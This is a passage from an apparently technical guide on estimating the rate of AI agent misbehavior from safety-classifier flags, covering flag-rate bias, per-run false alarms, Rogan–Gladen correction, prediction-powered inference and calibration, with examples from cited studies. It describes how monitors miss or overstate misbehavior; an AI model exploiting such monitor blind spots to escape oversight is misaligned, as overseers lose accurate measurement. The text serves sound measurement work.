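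A threshold chosen so that the flag rate equals the prevalence gives the wrong rate when the prevalence changes. While the two are equal, precision equals sensitivity, because the number of flagged items is the same as the number of bad ones. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calls choosing a threshold this way "ill-conceived", because the balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the prevalence. Suppose the company finds a threshold with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 0.02 percent. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, there are about 200 false alarms and 200 missed cases per million items, so the flag rate is correct. If prevalence falls to 0.02 percent, the flag rate is 0.036 percent, which is 80 percent too high, and if prevalence rises to 0.5 percent, the flag rate is 0.42 percent, which is too low.

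Forman tested classify and count on 21 text classification tasks, with the share of positives in the test set ranging from 5 to 95 percent. More training data did not make the counts converge on the true values, because each classifier remained tuned to one share of positives. Matching the training share to the test share did not give the most accurate counts either. When 20 percent of the test items were positive, the counts were most accurate with about 30 percent positives in the training data. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that unadjusted counts can work in principle if they are correct on the training set and prevalence is the same, or nearly the same, in the new data. This is of limited practical use, because someone who already knows that prevalence hasn't changed has little reason to measure it.

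Flag rates can also be much too low. Forman notes that a classifier trained for accuracy on data with few positives will tend to favor the negative label and undercount positives. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report an extreme case with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check for failed test conversations flagged none of 100, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check only looked for technical failures, such as the agent returning no reply, and applied a few fixed rules, so its flag rate would have been about zero however common the other defects were.

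The same system also used a language model to write notes on possible bugs. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, while the check again flagged none. The system's flag rate was therefore either 0 or 57 percent, depending on which output is counted. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check had flagged 121, or 32 percent, and in all of them the agent had failed to respond.

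### Do more flags mean more misbehavior?

A company might accept that its flag rate is too high and still hope to use it as a trend. If the error is the same every month, a rise should mean that misbehavior has become more common. Here is what happens to the running example under four sets of conditions:

| Change | Prevalence | False positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.08% |
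| Misbehavior doubles | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.16% |
| False alarms become slightly more common | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.18% |
| Misbehavior doubles and false alarms become slightly rarer | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.06% |

Doubling misbehavior raises the flag rate by only 7 percent, while a small drift in the false positive rate raises it by 9 percent with no change in misbehavior. In the last row, the flag rate has fallen even though misbehavior has doubled.

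*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives that, when both error rates stay fixed, the difference between two flag rates is J times the true difference in prevalence. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. With a J of 0.79, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in prevalence raises the flag rate by 0.079 points, which is a modest loss. The relative change shrinks much more because most flags are false alarms. It is roughly the relative change in prevalence multiplied by the precision, so if misbehavior doubles, flags increase by only about 7 percent.

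More data does not solve this. With a million transcripts a month, the difference between two months' flag rates has a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points. The rises in the second and third rows of the table are both more than five times that, so an ordinary significance test would detect either one but could not distinguish between them. To attribute the rise of 0.079 points to misbehavior, the company would have to know that its false positive rate had not risen from 1.00 to 1.08 percent.

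A rise in flags shows a rise in misbehavior only if sensitivity and the false positive rate both stay the same and sensitivity is the higher of the two. In practice, the company has to keep the same classifier version, threshold, policy and unit of counting, and apply the classifier to the same part of its traffic. Even then, a new mix of customers can change the false positive rate, as in the earlier example of the banks. Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas at Pinterest, daily movements came less from sampling error than from label quality and changes in the mix of topics.

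A medical example shows how much depends on error rates staying fixed. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician, studied fatal infections after childbirth and used all deaths among the mothers as a stand-in for deaths from infection. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* compares two periods in which mortality differed by 8.0 percentage points, and recalculates the difference under various assumptions about how many deaths had other causes. The result changed markedly only when the misclassification rate differed between the periods, in which case it ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0 point.

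Comparisons between AI models have the same weakness, since a classifier may make more mistakes on one model's output than on another's. Fiedler had two language models judge Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw judgments put it behind by 12.7 points with one judge and 11.5 with the other, and both 95 percent confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at evaluating Gemma 3, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. If a company compares the flag rates of its old and new agents, a difference in writing style could mislead it in the same way.

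### Adding up the scores

An analyst could estimate the number of bad transcripts by adding up the scores instead of counting flags, so that a transcript with a score of 0.3 counts as three tenths of a bad one. The total is the expected number of bad transcripts if the scores are calibrated on the traffic being measured. Forman rejects this as a general method because scores lose their calibration when prevalence changes.

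The score bands from the previous section show how large the error can be. Suppose the developers calibrated the classifier on a data set in which half the transcripts were bad. Each transcript would then receive one of three scores:

| Band | Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | Transcripts | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.998 | 1,399 | 1,396 |
| Middle | 0.978 | 9,391 | 9,184 |
| Bottom | 0.168 | 989,210 | 166,254 |

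The scores add up to about 176,800, which would put the share of bad transcripts at 17.7 percent. This is a far worse estimate than the flag rate of 1.08 percent, even though the scores rank the three bands correctly. Almost all of the error comes from the bottom band, where 989,210 transcripts each add 0.168 to the total but only 200 are bad.

The average score is no better than the flag rate for tracking trends in misbehavior. It follows the same formula, with the average scores of bad and fine transcripts in place of sensitivity and the false positive rate. If misbehavior doubled, the average score would rise only from 17.68 to 17.75 percent.

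### Flagged steps and flagged runs

An agent's run may contain hundreds of steps, and many monitoring systems score each step and flag the whole run if any step exceeds the threshold. A false positive rate that looks tiny for a step can then be large for a run. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless steps, and false alarms are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 harmless steps is

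1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 18.1 percent.

To keep false alarms to 1 percent of runs, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one step in 20,000.

False alarms are probably not independent. A phrase that triggers the classifier once may recur throughout a run, so the alarms cluster in fewer runs. If 0.1 percent of steps trigger a false alarm and each run has 200 steps, the share of runs with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if every step in those runs triggers one, to 20 percent, if no run has more than one. The company therefore can't calculate this share from the rate per step and has to measure it on whole runs.

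*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on language models' reasoning. Each monitor judged every step without seeing later ones, and a trace counted as flawed if the monitor objected to any step. The best monitor, Fable 5, wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of sound traces, while the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly flagged 82.2 percent. The paper notes that the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the trace.

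Longer runs can therefore raise the flag rate per run by themselves. If the company's agents take on longer tasks and the average run grows from 200 to 400 steps, the share of harmless runs with a false alarm rises from about 18 to 33 percent. The flag rate per run nearly doubles even though the classifier and the agents' conduct at each step are unchanged. The flag rate per step stays close to 0.1 percent. Real misbehavior per run may also rise, since a longer run gives an agent more opportunities, but we can't tell that apart from the extra false alarms using the flags alone.

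Counts of different things can't be combined into one figure. Zhang and colleagues report that automated checks caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. They decline to merge these results because a recurring problem and a single defect are different units. For the same reason, the 23 defects in 100 conversations do not mean that 23 percent of the conversations had a defect, since one conversation may contain several.

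### What flags can support

With only flags and review results, the safest claim a company can make is a lower bound on the share of transcripts that were bad. If reviewers read all 10,790 flagged transcripts and judge them correctly, they confirm 800 bad ones, so at least 0.08 percent of the month's million transcripts were bad. This bound requires no assumption about the transcripts nobody read. If the team has time to read only 1,000 transcripts from the top band, it confirms about 286, and the bound falls to 0.029 percent.

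This bound rises when the company hires more reviewers, so it is a poor measure of change. It also gives no evidence that misbehavior is rare. The ordering agent's check produced no flags to review, so its lower bound is zero, which is true of any system.

Reviewers' mistakes can make the bound wrong. The queue contains 9,990 false alarms, so if reviewers wrongly confirm just over 2 percent of them, and also confirm all the real cases, the total exceeds the true number of 1,000. Errors of that size are realistic. In Pinterest's tests against expert labels, a majority vote of three human reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, so the single reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9 percent of the harmless items in the first area. Reading every confirmed case a second time is a precaution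 that takes little work, because there are so few of them. Zhang and colleagues used a second reviewer to try to refute each finding, and only 85 of 147 suspected problems were confirmed.

An upper bound requires an assumption about how many cases the classifier misses. If the company assumes that sensitivity is at least 50 percent, the 800 confirmed cases are at least half of the total, so there are at most 1,600. Prevalence then lies between 0.08 and 0.16 percent. The false positive rate doesn't affect this range, because the reviewers have already removed the false alarms.

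Without any reviews, the company has to assume a range for each error rate and find every prevalence that could have produced the observed flag rate. Without those assumptions, a flag rate of 1.08 percent is compatible with any prevalence, from zero, if every flag is false, to 100 percent, if the classifier catches only 1.08 percent of bad transcripts. The next table assumes sensitivity is between 70 and 90 percent.

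| Assumed false positive rate | Possible prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.9% to 1.05% | 0.03% to 0.26% |
| 0.5% to 1.5% | 0% to 0.83% |

In the second row the interval includes zero, so the flags don't even establish that any misbehavior occurred.

Epidemiologists call this approach partial identification. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applied it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the accuracy of the tests was unknown and the people tested were not a random group. Even a wide interval can settle a question, and the paper's bounds on the fatality rate ruled out the speculation that the disease was no deadlier than flu. The paper recommends assuming a range for sensitivity rather than for predictive values, such as precision, because a range for precision already implies something about prevalence. The two error rates may also constrain each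 other, and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) proves that ignoring this constraint makes the bounds on prevalence needlessly wide. It also suggests repeating the calculation over time. For a safety team, the resulting series of intervals would show uncertainty that a single line on a chart leaves out.

Finally, flags can support a claim about whether misbehavior rose or fell if the company scores both months' transcripts with the same classifier version and threshold, which removes one source of drift. The traffic may also have changed in a way that affects false alarms, and people have to review some of the flagged items to check. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat an unusual rise as suspect until someone investigates it, since label errors tend to inflate the figures for rare violations. They relabel the same items and send the positives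 that most influence the estimate to experts.

A rise in the flag rate can show that misbehavior has increased even if the classifier's error rates have changed slightly. Suppose the company has good evidence that sensitivity is unchanged and that the false positive rate has risen by no more than 0.05 percentage points. False alarms can then explain a rise of at most 0.05 points in the flag rate, so a rise of 0.079 points means that misbehavior has become more common. A rise of 0.04 points could come from false alarms alone, so it wouldn't show whether misbehavior had increased.

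## Can labelled examples correct a flag rate?

A company doesn't have to guess its classifier's error rates. It can have people label a set of transcripts, run the classifier on the same set, and count how many of the bad ones and how many of the fine ones receive a flag. It can then take the formula from the previous section, flag rate = false positive rate + J × prevalence, and rearrange it:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / J.

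In the running example, this gives (0.01079 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, which is the true prevalence. The subtraction removes the false alarms, and the division corrects for the missed cases. The divisor is J rather than sensitivity because the formula subtracts 1 percent of all million transcripts, including the 1,000 bad ones, which can't produce false alarms.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and quantification researchers call it adjusted classify and count.

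*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains where the formula fails. If J is zero, the classifier flags bad and fine transcripts equally often, so the flag rate contains no information about prevalence. The formula can also give impossible estimates, which are negative when the flag rate is below the measured false positive rate and above 100 percent when it is above the measured sensitivity. An impossible estimate means that either the error rates came from a different kind of material or chance has distorted one of the measurements.

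When there are few labels, chance often makes the corrected rate wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalog. For a film catalog, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### How many labels does the correction need?

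Let π be the prevalence, F the flag rate, f the false positive rate and s the sensitivity. The company calculates F from n transcripts, f from m₀ labelled negatives and s from m₁ labelled positives. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

Each term in the brackets comes from one of the three measurements. For each measurement, the table shows what the standard error (the square root of the variance) would be in the running example if that measurement were the only source of uncertainty.

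| Measurement | Based on | Standard error of the prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1,000,000 transcripts | 0.013 points |
| False positive rate | 2,000 labelled negatives | 0.28 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 labelled positives | 0.005 points |

The middle term dominates because misbehavior is rare. The factor (1 − π)² is almost 1, so any error in the false positive rate carries almost fully into the estimate. The factor π² is one in a million, so the company needs only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Dividing by J² then enlarges all three terms, and enlarges them much more when the classifier is weak.

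A standard error of 0.28 points is too large to estimate a prevalence of 0.1 percent usefully, because the 95 percent confidence interval would run from zero to about 0.65 percent. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 points would take roughly 400,000 labelled negatives, because a standard error 14 times smaller needs about 200 times as many labels.

Minimizing the variance formula directly would have the company label about 250 negatives for every positive. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget gives only about 20. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence, which is reasonable only for a very accurate classifier, and here the flag rate is almost 11 times the prevalence.

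Medical studies have run into the same problem. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had measured the test's false positive rate on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7 percent, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

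According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, an early COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a revised infection rate estimate of 1.2 percent before demographic weighting, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. One reanalysis widened the interval to 0 to 2.1 percent. It put the test's false positive rate between 0.2 and 1.2 percent, so false positives could have been as common as the estimated infections.

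Analysts can hide this uncertainty by treating the error rates as exact. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize the usual application of the estimator for treating them this way. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common interval methods also treat them as exact. Rogan and Gladen's own interval does not, but it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps in small samples.

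*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. About one report in a thousand is a true case, which is close to the prevalence in the running example. At that prevalence, the paper says, the corrected count "becomes meaningless" unless the false positive rate is almost zero. The paper therefore applied the correction only to a pre-selected group of reports in which positives were about a thousand times as common. This keeps the arithmetic stable, but the corrected count covers only cases in that group.

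### Would it be better to skip the classifier?

A company that can label 400,000 transcripts has little need for the correction. If it chose them at random from the month's traffic, about 400 would be bad, and it could report that share, 0.1%, directly. The standard error would be 0.005 percentage points, a quarter of the correction's standard error with the same number of labels. The correction therefore needs about 16 times as many random labels as a simple count to be equally precise.

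Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the correction is better than a simple count of human labels. If the company has unlimited classifier output and the classifier is equally accurate on positives and negatives, then at 90 percent accuracy the correction is better only when prevalence is between about 17 and 83 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, it is still worse when prevalence is below about 1 percent. To meet the condition, the classifier in the running example would need a false positive rate of about 0.05 percent, a twentieth of its actual rate.

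The researchers also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

These comparisons assume that every estimate needs new labels. Rogan–Gladen is attractive mainly because a company can measure its classifier's error rates once and reuse them every month, so even collecting 400,000 labels might eventually take less work than labelling new cases for each estimate. The dispute described below is mainly about whether a company can safely reuse those error rates.

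### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating error rates, a company can start from a random sample that people have labelled and use the classifier to improve it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general version of this approach. For prevalence, the estimate is

average human label in the sample + (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample),

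where a human label is 1 for a bad transcript and 0 for a fine one. The term in parentheses corrects for bad luck in the draw. If the sample happens to contain fewer flagged transcripts than the traffic as a whole, it probably contains too few bad ones as well, so the method raises the estimate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues rearrange the same sum as the flag rate in all traffic minus the "rectifier", their term for the classifier's average error in the sample. They acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages and call it the "difference estimator". They extended the idea to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that are valid however bad the predictions are.

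Valid intervals can still be very wide. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, and people label 10,000 random transcripts and find 12 bad ones, or 0.12 percent. The classifier flags 115 of the 10,000, or 1.15 percent, compared with 1.08 percent of all traffic. The adjusted estimate is 0.12 + (1.08 − 1.15) = 0.05 percent, which is further from the true prevalence than the 0.12 percent from the labels alone. Most flags are false alarms, so a few extra flags in the sample are weak evidence that it has extra bad transcripts.

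A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the term in parentheses by a weight chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. The weight is close to 1 when the classifier nearly always agrees with people's labels and close to 0 when its outputs barely predict them. Here the best weight is about 0.07, and the estimate becomes 0.115 percent. The next table compares the methods on 10,000 random labels and a million classifier outputs, using each method's variance formula and the true rates from the running example.

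| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 0.10 points |
| PPI++, best weight | 0.031 points |

PPI++ improves on the estimate from human labels alone by about as much as 600 extra labels would. The gain is much larger for more common behavior. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 30 percent, PPI++ would cut the estimate's variance by about 70 percent, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels.

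The company has to estimate the best weight. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that this takes labelled data too, so the company has to use the same labels to estimate both the average and how well the predictions match the truth. When the sample contains only about ten bad transcripts, chance has a large influence on the weight. The promise that PPI++ never does worse than human labels alone therefore holds for large samples but can fail for small ones.

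### Where do the labels come from?

The Rogan–Gladen correction works with any mix of bad and fine transcripts in the labelled set. A company could label 1,000 of each, even if live traffic has 999 fine transcripts for every bad one. But the correction relies on the label shift assumption, which requires the classifier to flag bad transcripts at the same rate in the labelled set as in live traffic, and likewise for fine transcripts.

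In its basic form, prediction-powered inference requires the labelled transcripts to be a random sample of the traffic the company wants to measure. The classifier must also be independent of those labels, so the company can't use them to train it or choose its threshold. The company doesn't need to know the classifier's error rates beforehand or assume they stay constant, because it can estimate the current errors from each new labelled sample.

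To see how much the choice matters, suppose that prevalence triples from 0.1 to 0.3 percent while the error rates stay the same. The flag rate rises from 1.079 to 1.237 percent. If the company reuses last month's labels, and we ignore sampling error, it gets these estimates:

| Method | Estimate when the true prevalence is 0.3% |
|---|---|
| Last month's human labels alone | 0.10% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.30% |
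| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 0.26% |
| PPI++, last month's best weight | 0.11% |

PPI++ had the smallest standard error when the labels were fresh, but its estimate barely reflects the change. It gets its precision by relying on the human labels, which are from last month.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate can be far off if the false positive rate is wrong. Suppose the company measures a false positive rate of 0.5 percent on short, tidy benchmark transcripts, but the rate in live traffic is 1 percent. The corrected prevalence is then 0.73 percent, more than seven times the true figure of 0.1 percent. An error in sensitivity has a smaller effect. If the classifier flags 95 percent of the misbehavior that testers deliberately provoke but only 80 percent of real cases, using the testers' figure lowers the estimate only from 0.1 to about 0.084 percent.

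Published corrections often assume, without checking, that error rates measured on labelled examples apply to the rest of the data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether points from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. Researchers measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume the same error rates applied to such pairs, which they describe as "plausible but untested".

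Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so a different labeller can produce a different corrected rate. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a language model to classify Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The model marked 23.3 percent as educational, which the Rogan–Gladen correction reduced to 19.5 percent using the annotators' agreed labels. Using one annotator's labels instead gave 12.7 percent, and using the other's gave 24.0 percent. If a safety team's policy on misbehavior is unclear, disagreement between labellers could easily affect the corrected rate more than the choice of estimator does.

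### The dispute over language models as judges

Researchers have recently disagreed about which correction to use when a language model judges other models' answers. The statistical problem is the same as for a safety classifier, with "correct" in place of "bad". But correct answers are usually much more common than serious misbehavior, so the published tests are easier for the corrections than a safety team's data would be.

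Lee and colleagues favor Rogan–Gladen because of label shift, which occurs when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the data being evaluated. Human labels are expensive, so teams tend to collect one labelled set, often to study the judge's mistakes, and reuse it on new data where that share is different. In one simulation, the judge accepted 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. With 1,000 answers to evaluate and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did. In another simulation, true accuracy was 50 percent, but accuracy in the labelled set ranged from 25 to 75 percent. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased across that range, while the prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

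The simulation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, which favors Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length or style of an answer could break this assumption in practice. They suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which requires enough labels in each group.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, reach a different recommendation because they assume that people label a random part of the data being measured. Under that assumption, they prove that Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance in large samples than even the basic prediction-powered estimate, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible variance when labels and judgments are both yes or no. So the 0.031 points in the earlier table is close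 to the minimum for any method that has only flags and 10,000 random labels.

Chen and colleagues simulated data sets of 2,000 items, with 1, 5 or 10 percent of the items labelled and judges that were right 60 to 80 percent of the time. With the weakest judges, Rogan–Gladen's confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The researchers then took Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, between 414 and 494 for each pair, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random 10 percent of the votes as known, estimated Claude's win rate from those votes and the judges' verdicts, and repeated this 1,000 times.

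| Method | Average width of the 90% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. But the PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks, because the standard formula would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 known votes alone. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts probably added little or nothing. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that human votes alone did better on this benchmark.

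The two papers' results are therefore compatible. Chen and colleagues leave label shift to future work, while Lee and colleagues handle it but accept a larger variance. A company that can label a random sample of this month's traffic has no reason to use Rogan–Gladen for that month. If it has to rely on older labels and prevalence may have changed, it can't safely use PPI++. It can use Rogan–Gladen or another estimator for shifted populations, but only with good evidence that the error rates have stayed the same.

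### When reused error rates reverse a comparison

Fiedler tested what happens when that evidence is missing. The biology questions mentioned earlier came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. With Gemma 4 as the judge, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Most of the difference arose because the judges rejected more of Gemma 3's correct reasoning. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen 2.5's correct reasoning but 75 percent of Gemma 3's.

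Fiedler set aside a third of the 717 questions to measure error rates. One design used the error rates from Qwen 2.5's answers alone for both models. A company might do this if it had labelled its current model's output and wanted to test a possible replacement without paying for more labels. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals. The true lead was 4.8 points.

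| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen 2.5's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw judgments already had the wrong sign, and the correction with shared error rates made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. The correction is meant to restore a difference that the judge has weakened, but here the judge had created the difference, so the correction enlarged an error. When both models share the same error rates, the false positive rate cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J.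 A raw difference of −12.7 divided by a J of 0.38 gives about −33.

Using separate error rates removes the false confidence but makes the intervals too wide to be informative. With the same number of labels as the shared design, PPI++ gets the direction of the difference between the models right, but it overstates the lead, and one of its two intervals excludes the true value. When J is very low, PPI++ gives the judge little weight and relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, so the overestimate probably reflects an unusually large gap between the models on those questions.

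Fiedler also proves that sharing labels between models doesn't solve the problem for PPI++. When PPI++ estimates one model's accuracy from another model's labels, only a weight of 1/J removes the bias, and that weight makes the formula identical to Rogan–Gladen. Any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models is also divided by J, so it biases the estimate most when the judge is weak.

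The same problem can occur with a good classifier if the behavior is rare. Suppose a company measures a false positive rate of 1.0 percent on its old agent and reuses it for a new one. The new agent misbehaves just as often, but it writes in a slightly different style, and the classifier flags 1.1 percent of its harmless transcripts. The corrected prevalence is 0.1 percent for the old agent and 0.23 percent for the new one. J is 0.79, so dividing by it adds little to the error. The estimate more than doubles because the change of 0.1 points in the false positive rate is as large as the prevalence.

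Fiedler recommends that researchers report each model's J and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. On math questions, Gemma 3's true lead was 0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. But the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

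Measuring error rates separately takes many labels, even when the classifier is reasonably good. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each side of a comparison, with 48 labelled examples per side. The interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. The paper adds that more labels would narrow the interval but would not show that error rates from the labelled set apply to the cases being measured.

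### When the classifier flags nothing

No correction can recover a prevalence from zero flags. The automated check on Zhang and colleagues' food-and-drink ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is 0 minus the false positive rate, so the estimate is zero or negative for any positive J. If the check can't detect these defects at all and never raises a false alarm, J is also zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

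Zero flags can put an upper limit on the share of conversations that are bad if the company knows from other evidence what share of bad conversations its classifier catches (its sensitivity). For example, if sensitivity were 20 percent and more than about 15 percent of conversations were bad, the chance of seeing no flags in 100 conversations would be less than 5 percent. But the only evidence on sensitivity in this batch is that the check caught 0 of 23 defects. The 95 percent interval for sensitivity runs from 0 to 14 percent, and if sensitivity may be zero, zero flags put no upper limit on the share of bad conversations.

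Prediction-powered inference still gives an estimate here, but only from the human labels. The flag rate is zero both in the sample and in all traffic, so the adjustment is zero and the estimate is the average human label.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a check with a sensitivity of around 20 percent flagged 10 percent of conversations, the true prevalence would be between 29 and 56 percent. The exact figure depends on the sensitivity and on the false positive rate, which they assume is between 0 and 5 percent. They present this only as an illustration. Nobody had measured the check's false positive rate, and the sensitivity came from counts of recurring problems, whereas the formula requires the share of bad conversations that the check flags.

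The study is small, and its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues work at a company, Lumivate, and all their data come from one commercial agent serving one coffee brand in Singapore. The conversations came from a test generator that favored difficult scenarios, such as changing an order several times before confirming it, so the check would probably have caught a larger share of the defects in ordinary traffic. The count of 23 comes from one analyst's review. These limits don't affect the point about zero flags, which follows from arithmetic.

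The human reviewers missed defects too. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of those the defect was real and one of them had missed it. A correction based on either person's labels would have counted some defective conversations as fine.

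## Does calibrating the scores solve the problem?

The corrections in the previous section use only flags, so a transcript that scores 0.71 counts the same as one that scores 0.99. A company can instead use its labelled transcripts to estimate how often transcripts with each score are bad. This map from scores to probabilities is called a calibration curve. If the curve is accurate, the average probability over all traffic equals the prevalence, and the company needs no threshold or error rates.

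The calibration curve is only reliable for the population the labeled cases came from. When misbehavior is rare, a tiny error in the curve can also make the estimated rate of misbehavior badly wrong.

### Fitting a calibration curve

Suppose a company is studying a fairly common problem, such as agents ignoring an instruction. It labels 1,000 random transcripts and finds the problem in 90. To keep the table small, suppose the classifier gives only five different scores. The last four columns show the probability each calibration method assigns to each score.

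| Score | Labelled | Bad | Binning | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 91% |
| Average over all 1,000 | | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |

Binning groups transcripts with similar scores and uses the share of bad ones in each group as the probability that a transcript in that group is bad. It assumes nothing about the shape of the curve relating scores to probabilities, but chance can distort the estimate for a group with few labels. Here the probability falls from 6 to 3 percent between scores of 0.3 and 0.5, perhaps only because the sample is small. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) found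 that groups with equal numbers of items were more robust to systematic errors in the scores than groups covering equally wide score ranges.

Isotonic regression adds the rule that the probability cannot fall as the score rises. It merges neighboring groups that break the rule, so the scores 0.3 and 0.5 share a rate of 15 in 300, or 5 percent. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but is more prone to overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the labels for real ones.

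Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve. It takes the log-odds z of each score and calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

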